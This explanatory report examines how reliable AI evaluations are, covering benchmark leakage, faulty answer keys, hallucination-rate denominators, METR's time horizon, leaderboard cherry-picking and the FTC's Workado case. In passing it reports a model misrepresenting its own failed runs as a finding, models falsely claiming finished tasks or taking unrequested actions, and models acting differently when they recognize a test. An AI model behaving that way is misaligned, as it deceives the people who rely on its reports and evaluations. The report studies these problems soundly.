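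Test questions that leak into training data raise scores. In their review, Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, models did significantly worse on it, probably because the original had leaked. Bean and colleagues also stress that leaks can happen even when developers act in good faith.

It is harder to determine how much leakage inflates the scores of today's best models, but the physics test provides a related measurement. Most agents scored about the same without web access. Opus stayed at 92%, and Astra fell from 98% to 92%. Yet many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers that the agents mostly had not received. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. That is useful to a working physicist, but a test built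 from published material could largely measure memory when its users think it measures reasoning. Even these unpublished problems may have partly leaked, because some of the experts used AI tools while solving them.

A secret test protects better against leaks, but it also makes mistakes in the answer key harder for outsiders to find. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

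### Faulty answer keys and graders

Those mistakes can be very large. Ansari and colleagues noticed that frontier models scored poorly on leading physics benchmarks, while working physicists reported that the same kinds of model were highly capable. They recruited faculty and graduate researchers to check six benchmarks, each working in their own subfield. For every apparent error, the expert decided whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the question or its official solution was flawed.

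On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the experts blamed the model for only four of the 152 cases they examined. Some of the grading faults were elementary. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the automatic grader gave the model no credit for answering P/(3√6), which equals the official solution of √6P/18.

Corrected scores were much higher. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a benchmark in condensed matter theory. The condensed matter result is more convincing because the experts kept 49 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grading method before and after. For Humanity's Last Exam, the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. If the model had failed all the excluded questions, removing them would by itself have raised the score to about 82%.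 The size of the increase on this exam therefore depends heavily on the experts' judgement that the excluded questions were defective.

On four of the six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the audit's experts looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This is an efficient way to find correct answers marked wrong, but it can't find wrong answers marked correct, so the true scores could be somewhat lower than the corrected ones.

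A third benchmark, CritPt, shows how much the marking procedure can affect a score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt's 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on the 56 they examined, before repairing any questions. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but they couldn't trace each disagreement to its cause because they had no access to the official solutions and had to derive their own.

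Newly written questions can have errors too. Chandra and colleagues collected theirs from specialists in each field, and at first thought Astra had missed several more questions than the one it finally missed. When they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases. After the final runs, they also found two questions that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they widened the answer key to accept the choices the agents had made.

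Most of these faults made models look weaker than they were, so a developer that wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities has little incentive to look for them. Checking the answer key also gets harder as models improve, because fewer people can tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can have a perfect answer key and still measure something other than the ability its users care about. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Most of the papers defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

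A test's content can limit what we can conclude from its scores in ways that are easy to overlook. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on that exam doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward numbers.

These percentages come from a review of conference papers up to 2024, which leaves out most of the private tests that companies cite in their model reports. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Still, the gaps are too large for disagreements between reviewers to explain.

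NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. So if a model solved questions labelled "expert", a reader can't safely infer that it would solve easier ones, although that inference would be reasonable for a human student. NIST leaves open the possibility that the labels may also be poor guides to how hard the questions are for people.

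Chandra and colleagues tested only well-defined physics calculations with answers they could check, so a headline saying that Astra is 98% as good as a theoretical physicist would also overstate the results. They describe such calculations as a late stage of research. Someone first has to decide which question is worth asking and turn it into a calculation, and in their experience current agents are much weaker at that. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this impression and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

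Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The International Network warns that this can happen even if the model's written output never mentions being tested.

### What a reader could detect from the report alone

Sampling error is the easiest problem to find. Anyone with the score and the number of questions can calculate a basic confidence interval in a minute, even if the developer left it out. If the report also gives the number of groups of related questions, the reader can work out the worst case for that interval. A paired comparison of two models requires each model's marks on individual questions, which model reports rarely include.

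A detailed report can expose an obviously weak elicitation set-up, such as a single attempt, a tight limit on output or safeguards that the developer left on. But someone has to run the model again to find out how much better it would have done with more effort.

Leaked questions and faulty answer keys are even harder for a reader to check. A report can describe how the developer searched its training data for test questions, but a reader can't repeat the search. An outsider with access to the model can look for a drop in performance on new questions, as researchers did with GSM8K. To find errors in an answer key, experts need the questions, the model's answers and preferably the official solutions. The report alone is likely to give a reader at most a hint of a problem. The physics audit began when low scores didn't match what physicists were seeing in their own work.

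Among the faults that the confidence interval doesn't capture, poor construct validity is the only one a careful reader can often detect without access to the model. A virologist who sees a few sample questions can tell whether they call for practical troubleshooting or textbook facts, and whether the developer's conclusion goes beyond what they test. This can reveal a mismatch between the test and the conclusion, but confirming that they match takes evidence from outside the test.

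A report may disclose that a model recognized tests without giving readers a way to account for it. The blogger cheema makes this complaint about Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal signs of recognizing a test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, it offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers don't know in which direction to adjust the results.

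## How can measurement uncertainty be explained to non-specialists?

Readers can misunderstand a score even when the sampling error is small, because they may not know what the percentage is a percentage of. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of factual knowledge. Astra gave wrong answers to between 12% and 21% of the questions, but a reader could easily conclude from the 59% figure that it makes up more than half of its answers.

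### What the 59% measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of the same name with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer a question correctly, wrongly or partially, or it can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct.

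Leaving out the questions a model got right is a sensible way to measure whether it admits ignorance, since they provide little evidence of that. But a model that knows more has fewer questions left to count, so it can have a high rate of wrong answers among them while making few mistakes overall.

The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the test's launch that a correct answer adds a point to the net score, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal counts as zero. Readers can use these figures to work out how many of a typical 1,000 questions a model got right, got wrong or refused to answer.

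| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% | 4% |

The two Gemini rows follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). For Fable, the percentage of wrong answers is its accuracy of 79% minus its net score of 67. For Opus, only an accuracy of about 65% fits both its hallucination rate of 50% and its net score of 48. All the inputs are rounded, so the counts could be off by about ten. The last column leaves out partial answers.

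Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives about a third fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A buyer who ranked the two models by hallucination rate would choose Opus, which makes more mistakes. Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but it gives only about two and a half times as many wrong answers, and it answers 210 more questions correctly.

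The range for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the same arithmetic. Artificial Analysis ranked its accuracy second, between Fable's 79% and Opus's 65%, so it did not answer 21% to 35% of the questions correctly. If it gave wrong answers to 59% of those, it gave roughly 120 to 210 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

The right denominator depends on the reader. Someone who has just received a confident answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong, which the last column shows. A company that wants to know how many errors its staff will have to catch needs the count per 1,000 questions. The hallucination rate is most useful to a developer training a model to say "I don't know".

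The net score isn't enough either, because it counts one wrong answer as cancelling one correct answer. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42. Per 1,000 questions, Astra had 630 correct answers and 189 wrong ones, while Argon had 500 correct and 75 wrong. That near-tie would mislead a hospital, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one.

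### How the figure changes in retelling

Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September 2026 and 4% in October, but the test had changed in between. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. A reader comparing the two reports could easily credit Google with an improvement that never happened.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, also affects the rate. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that the model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time". That figure is probably from the medium setting, and it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss also reported that the model answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers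 to at most about 2.3% of them. Reading 4.2% as a share of all questions therefore makes the model look worse than it was.

The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon ranked first at medium effort but second to Argon at high effort, so the claim is defensible only if it specifies the effort level, which the headline did not. Developers' own announcements can have the same problem. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra carried a disclaimer that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". A customer who runs the model at one fixed setting may never see all of those scores together.

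Some short summaries are roughly accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because wrong answers fell from 92% to 51% of the questions not answered correctly. The claim is also about right as a share of all questions. Astra gave 189 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and Sol must have given at least 340, because accuracy did not fall between the two models.

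GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. A reader can add these and get 114%, so they can't be shares of the same total.

Sampling error has almost nothing to do with this. With 6,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 63% extends only about 1.2 percentage points either way. Readers would still misunderstand the 59% if an evaluator printed that interval beside every score.

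### METR's time horizon

The "time horizon" that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports for each model is easy to misread because it looks like an everyday quantity. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

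In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (Later models have much longer ones.) The hours describe how long the task takes a person, and an agent that succeeds may finish much sooner. People often retell such a figure as "AI can now work on its own for five hours", a misreading that Kwa corrected in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR.

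People also tend to leave out the 50% success rate when they repeat the figure. On tasks of that length, METR expected Opus 4.5 to fail about half the time. If the required success rate is 80%, the model's horizon shrinks to 27 minutes. A manager who wants to hand over work without checking it would need a still higher success rate, so the horizon would be even shorter. It would also be a mistake to apply the figure to other kinds of work, since a model may do much better on self-contained software tasks than on a job that depends on knowing a project's history and the people involved.

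The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, about an elevenfold range. METR explained that the upper end was so high because its test had too few long tasks to rule out a long horizon. It was not suggesting that the model could handle 20-hour tasks. One sentence can explain most of this: "On software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours, this model succeeds roughly half the time, but the true length could be anywhere from two hours to twenty." The shorter version, "five hours," probably spreads because it makes a better headline.

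### What experiments have found

Psychologists have studied how the public responds to uncertain figures in fields other than AI. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

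Readers can also misinterpret probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested this vocabulary on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Respondents consistently interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the words. If the same holds for AI, a statement that a model is "very unlikely" to help a weapon builder would worry readers more than intended, and "very likely safe" would reassure them less.

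A third line of research concerns natural frequencies, which are counts of cases taken from one starting group. In the classic example, 10 of 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 95 of the other 990 also test positive. With these counts, readers can fairly easily see that only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. The same facts are much harder to combine when given as a 1% base rate, an 80% detection rate and a 9.6% false alarm rate. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students 15 such problems. The students solved 16% correctly with percentages and 46% with frequencies.

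Presenting probabilities as counts helps people reason about them, but most still get the answer wrong. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled 35 articles and found that counts raised the average share of correct answers from about 4% to about 24%. So an evaluator shouldn't just supply the counts. It is safer to do the division for readers and state the answer too.

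Natural frequencies should help people understand the hallucination rate, because the confusion comes from a hidden denominator. They are less obviously suited to explaining sampling error, which those experiments did not test. None of these studies used AI scores, and neither did the *Impact Assessment Card* trial. Reuel and colleagues have yet to test systematically how well people understand their Evaluation Cards. Applying the psychology to evaluation claims is reasonable, but someone should test directly whether it works.

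### Comparing the formats

The trade-offs are easier to see in the invented virology result, where the model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly and the developer would have added safeguards at 130 (65%).

| Format | The virology result in that format | What it preserves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 69% | The size of the sampling error, and the fact that 65% is inside it | Faults such as refusals or a wrong answer key |
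| Frequency statement | 124 of 200 correct; a model exactly at the line would do this badly about one time in five | The denominator and the role of chance | The same faults, and the range of plausible scores |
| Graded confidence | Low confidence that the model is below the line | An expert's view of all the evidence, including faults nobody can calculate | How the expert weighed it |
| Label | Virology knowledge: moderate. Tested by the developer | A quick comparison between products | The score, the threshold and how close they are |
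| Pass or fail | Below the safeguard line | The decision | Whether the score was 62% or 20% |

The general press sometimes reports intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) covered a contest in which people vote between interactive 3D scenes built by different models, and each model gets an Elo rating calculated from the votes. The article gave a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came second. Because the intervals don't overlap, a reader can be fairly sure that Fable's lead was not due to chance. A week later, GPT-6.2 Sol entered the ranking at 1,259, which is 12 points behind Fable and inside Fable's interval. A reader who still had the article could see that this gap might be due to chance.

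A newcomer can't tell from the interval whether 67 Elo points is a lot. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 67 points means that voters should prefer Fable's scene to Sonnet's about 60 times in 100. A lead of 12 points means about 52 times in 100. Most readers would find these rates more useful than the ratings.

Readers can also mistake a confidence interval for the probability they want to know. A legislator who sees "55% to 69%" will probably want to know how likely it is that the model's true rate is below the 65% line, which the interval doesn't show. An evaluator can calculate that probability by adding an assumption. If every true rate was equally plausible before the test, the probability is about 80%, which the climate panel would call "likely".

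That 80% accounts only for sampling error. If the model refused ten questions it might have been able to answer, an honest evaluator should be less confident than the calculation suggests, and no formula gives the size of the reduction. The best argument for graded confidence is that it is the only format in the table that can account for weak elicitation or a doubtful answer key. But it also depends more than the other formats on who does the grading. A developer that grades its own evidence can settle on "moderate confidence" without having to show why. The grade is more useful when the same sentence gives a numerical range and the main reason for the grade.

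Labels and pass marks suit people who have many products to compare and little time for each. They are most misleading near a threshold, where one more correct answer can turn a fail into a pass. Adding a third category, "too close to call", could reduce this problem by covering results whose interval includes the threshold, such as the virology result.

### One result for three readers

Suppose that the developer ran the virology test itself, with safeguards on and one attempt per question, and that ten of the answers marked wrong were refusals. A legislator could get this version:

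> The test does not settle whether the model is below the developer's safety line. The model answered 124 of 200 virology questions correctly, and the developer would have added safeguards at 130. A model exactly at the line would score this low about one time in five. The model also refused ten questions, and six more correct answers would have brought it to the line. No outsider has checked the marking. A test with about 1,000 new questions and the safeguards off would give a much firmer answer.

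The statement begins with the conclusion because a busy reader may stop there. It gives the gap as a number of questions, since "six more correct answers" is easier to picture than three percentage points. It leaves out the interval, which a technical annex could supply, and ends with something the legislator can ask for.

A downstream developer building a tool for virology laboratories has a different decision to make. The refusals matter far more to them than the safety line does.

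> With safeguards on and one attempt per question, the model scored 62% on 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses (95% confidence interval: 55% to 69%). It refused ten questions and answered 66 of the other 190 incorrectly, or about one in three. Another model that scores a few points higher on this test may be no better. The result applies only to the version tested and does not predict performance on other topics or on your users' questions.

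The explanation includes the interval here because the reader will probably compare it with intervals for other models. The error rate is calculated only from the questions the model answered, because those are the errors that would reach the tool's users.

For an ordinary user, most of this can go:

> This model correctly answered about 6 in 10 specialist questions about virus research in a test by the company that made it. People should not rely on it for laboratory safety. The test did not cover everyday health questions.

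An explanation should keep the uncertainty that could change the reader's decision and can usually drop the rest. The user would behave the same way whether the true rate was 55% or 69%, so the interval adds nothing. The limits of the test matter much more, because someone might reasonably assume that a model tested on virology gives good advice about flu. The full result still has to be available somewhere so that people can check whether the short versions are fair.

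### Trust and excuses for inaction

Experiments by Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces public trust only slightly, at least when it is given as a numerical range, although some communicators worry that the public will stop believing them. The experiments used figures about matters of public fact, and readers may react differently when a company admits doubts about a product it is selling. A small loss of trust could also be appropriate, because someone who believed that a score of 62% was exact trusted it more than the test justified.

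If a developer hides the uncertainty and publishes only a score of 62%, an outsider's rerun that gives 66% will make it look as if somebody cheated or made a mistake. If the developer also publishes the interval, readers can see that a difference of this size is normal.

The worry about inaction is more serious. A developer could say it has no proven reason to add safeguards because the virology result is inconclusive. A critic could use the same interval to demand them. Neither argument follows from the statistics, because the interval doesn't determine who should bear the risk of being wrong. The safety framework has to determine that before the test, by stating what happens if the result is inconclusive.

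The cautious rule requires safeguards unless the whole interval is below 65%, so it will sometimes require them for a model that doesn't need them. A model whose true rate is 60% would be exempted only about three times in ten with a 200-question test, but about nine times in ten with a 1,000-question test. If an inconclusive result instead meant release without safeguards, a developer would be better off with a small, imprecise test.

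A vague caveat, such as "evaluation is an immature science", is the most convenient excuse because it is true of every result and can therefore justify any decision. A specific caveat, such as "The line is inside the interval, and ten refusals could have changed the outcome", is much harder to use as an excuse because readers can see from it what the developer would have to do next.

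## What can users and business customers check for themselves?

Anyone who can use a product can test it, and a small test is sometimes enough to refute an exaggerated claim. From 2022 to 2024, the company Workado advertised a tool as able to tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's later complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the model inside the tool caught only 53.2% of AI-written text that wasn't academic. A customer could have asked a chatbot for 20 marketing paragraphs and pasted them into the free version, over several sessions if necessary. A tool that catches 98.3% of such texts would miss three or more of the 20 in fewer than one in 200 such tests, while a tool that catches 53.2% would almost always miss that many.

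The same test couldn't have confirmed the claim, because even if the tool had caught all 20, it might still have been missing up to about 14% of AI-written text.

### Testing a model on one's own work

Customers can also test models on their own work, which no public benchmark covers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at the research group Epoch AI did this with tasks they do regularly, marking each model's output against the standards they apply to employees. A score is the share of those standards the output met, and only 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. Their knowledge of the work helped staff spot errors that an outsider might have missed. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.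 Epoch also dropped basic charts from the test and partly automated that task, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

A small business could do something similar with 20 recent jobs. Before anyone sees the models' answers, it should write down what an acceptable answer needs and hide the models' names from whoever compares the answers. If two models were equally good, one of them would win by 12 to 8 or more about half the time, so a result like that is weak evidence that the winner is better. A win by 15 to 5 or more would happen only about 4% of the time.

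Running each job once can miss an intermittent failure. If a model fails a particular job one time in ten, five runs have only a 41% chance of showing a failure, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Few customers will run every job 29 times, but it may be worth doing for the one or two where a mistake would be expensive.

A saved set of jobs is also useful when a new version comes out. Suppose a model handled 18 of the 20 jobs in June and 14 in September, with four new failures and no new successes. If each change were equally likely to be a success or a failure, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The customer has reason to rerun those four jobs, but not yet to switch suppliers.

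### The limits of ordinary access

Marking the answers is usually the most time-consuming part of such tests. Running 20 jobs five times on each of two models produces 200 answers. At ten minutes per answer, a skilled employee would need more than 33 hours to mark them.

The product can also change after the test. Business customers can often request a dated version of a model, but chat app users get whatever the company is running that day. A developer can adjust the hidden instructions, the safeguards or the default effort setting without changing the product's name. A customer who has saved old answers may notice the difference but can't always tell what caused it. Once the developer has retired the old version, the customer can't rerun it.

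Some risks don't show up in ordinary use. Customers see how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so they can't check what the model in the invented virology case would do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. That takes deeper access than customers get. But customers have one advantage over professional evaluators, which is that real work contains fewer cues that might let a model recognize a test.

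Testers who try to bypass the safeguards would usually break the terms of service, and the company could close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

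US law still gives these testers little protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover tests for bias or dangerous knowledge, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on harmful outputs of generative AI from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that most obstacles researchers described came from the platforms' own rules. The office reviews exemptions every three years, so that outcome still applies in 2026.

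Voluntary schemes fill part of the gap. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published standard wording that companies can use to authorize good-faith AI testing. Some developers pay for reports of problems with a model's behaviour, and Meta's programme covers factors in catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the company decides which tests to authorize, and its ordinary terms still apply to a tester who wants to check a claim outside those limits.

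### Public leaderboards

Most people don't run tests and instead rely on somebody else's. The best-known public leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

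chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

This makes it possible to rank two models that have never been compared directly, if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. The study combined records of 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private versions from academic labs.

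Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because scores vary by chance. To show this, the team entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical entries would therefore beat its true score by about 22 points on average. Versions that differ should give a larger gain, but its size is unclear because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

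Companies also received unequal amounts of data from Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A company could climb the ranking this way without making its model much more useful to a law firm. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models can become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

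Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained to Arena that visitors rarely saw Cohere's model. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it.

Arena's operator, then called LMArena, rejected much of the criticism. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it replied publicly that it ranks only the model a company finally releases, and it disputed that entering many versions automatically gives an advantage. LMArena wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first reply because it didn't address cherry-picking. Ranking only released models doesn't prevent cherry-picking if the company chose which version to release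 by its score. If Arena counted only votes cast after the release, lucky early votes would no longer raise the model's score, but the company would still have picked the version that voters liked best.

Since then, Arena has become a large business. In September 2025, it launched a paid service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its visitors' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena now describes itself as a neutral third party, although its intended customers include the developers it ranks.

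It has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models take actions that nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. False reports of finished tasks are hard for casual voters to catch, because they have to check whether the model did the work.

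A buyer can reasonably use a leaderboard to choose three or four models to test, but it is a poor guide to choosing between models a few points apart. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on sale was the one that earned the score.

### Independent testers

Testing organizations can spend far more effort on each model than a voter does, but their results still depend on which tasks they choose. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie for first. In November 2026, Epoch also tested both models and four others on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and Fable scored 17 points higher. A company whose work resembled Epoch's would have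 been badly wrong to conclude from the index that the two models were interchangeable.

A combined score can hide large differences between fields. Lee's analysis of the previous generation, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. By October 23, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized the rankings in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable's overall score was also 166, so a buyer should check the date of any index figure.

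The 17-point gap comes from an October round of the work test that had only 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, so one or two unusual results can move an average a long way. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the models differently in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Both results can be right, because the two organizations tested different kinds of work. A business should give more weight to the test that more closely resembles its own work, but neither test can replace a trial on its own jobs.

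Independent testers can also check the tests that other people cite. In October, Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch had reviewed four more benchmarks and found one sound and three flawed. Epoch didn't have enough information to judge another four, so a customer reading a developer's announcement would have had little chance of judging them.

### Safety scorecards

Leaderboards and work tests mostly compare skill. For safety, the public can consult scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff gathered company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, each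 deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but its 2.28 points were only 0.02 short of a C+, so the change of letter means very little. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the experts agreed about a company.

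The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A company that published false evaluation results could therefore receive credit for them. Companies also control what they disclose, which makes it hard for the experts to distinguish poor safety work from good work that a company keeps private. Some indicators measure things other than safety work. One records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company's refusal to sign is little evidence of how well it tests its models, even if the reader agrees with the statement.

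Users can draw conclusions about a company's visible practices from the grades, especially when the grades are as far apart as a C+ and an F. A hospital might reasonably ask an F-rated company harder questions. But the grades can't show that a particular model is safe for summarizing patient records, because no one on the panel tested that. The index also isn't fully independent of the other substitutes, since the institute used Arena's rankings to help decide which companies to grade.

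### When a claim turns out to be false

False claims about a product's accuracy can break ordinary consumer law, as in the FTC's case against Workado, which sold an AI-text detector. Students in Norway had built the detector's model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and claimed it also worked on text from other systems, including Claude and Bard, but ran no tests of its own on such text. The 98.3% accuracy figure came from the students' results on academic writing. The FTC found the contrary evidence in the same public test results, where the model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%.

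The advertisement was far from the truth, but the FTC's correction also used the wrong denominator. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general text as 53%, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its accuracy on all texts. If half the texts in the mixture were human-written and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly recognized about 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have mislabeled half of them.

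The FTC voted 3–0 for a final order that it says bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for several years. The proposed terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also required it to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order generally lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The terms gave customers no refund, though some had paid $49 a month. The disputed advertisements had stopped more than a year before the order became final.

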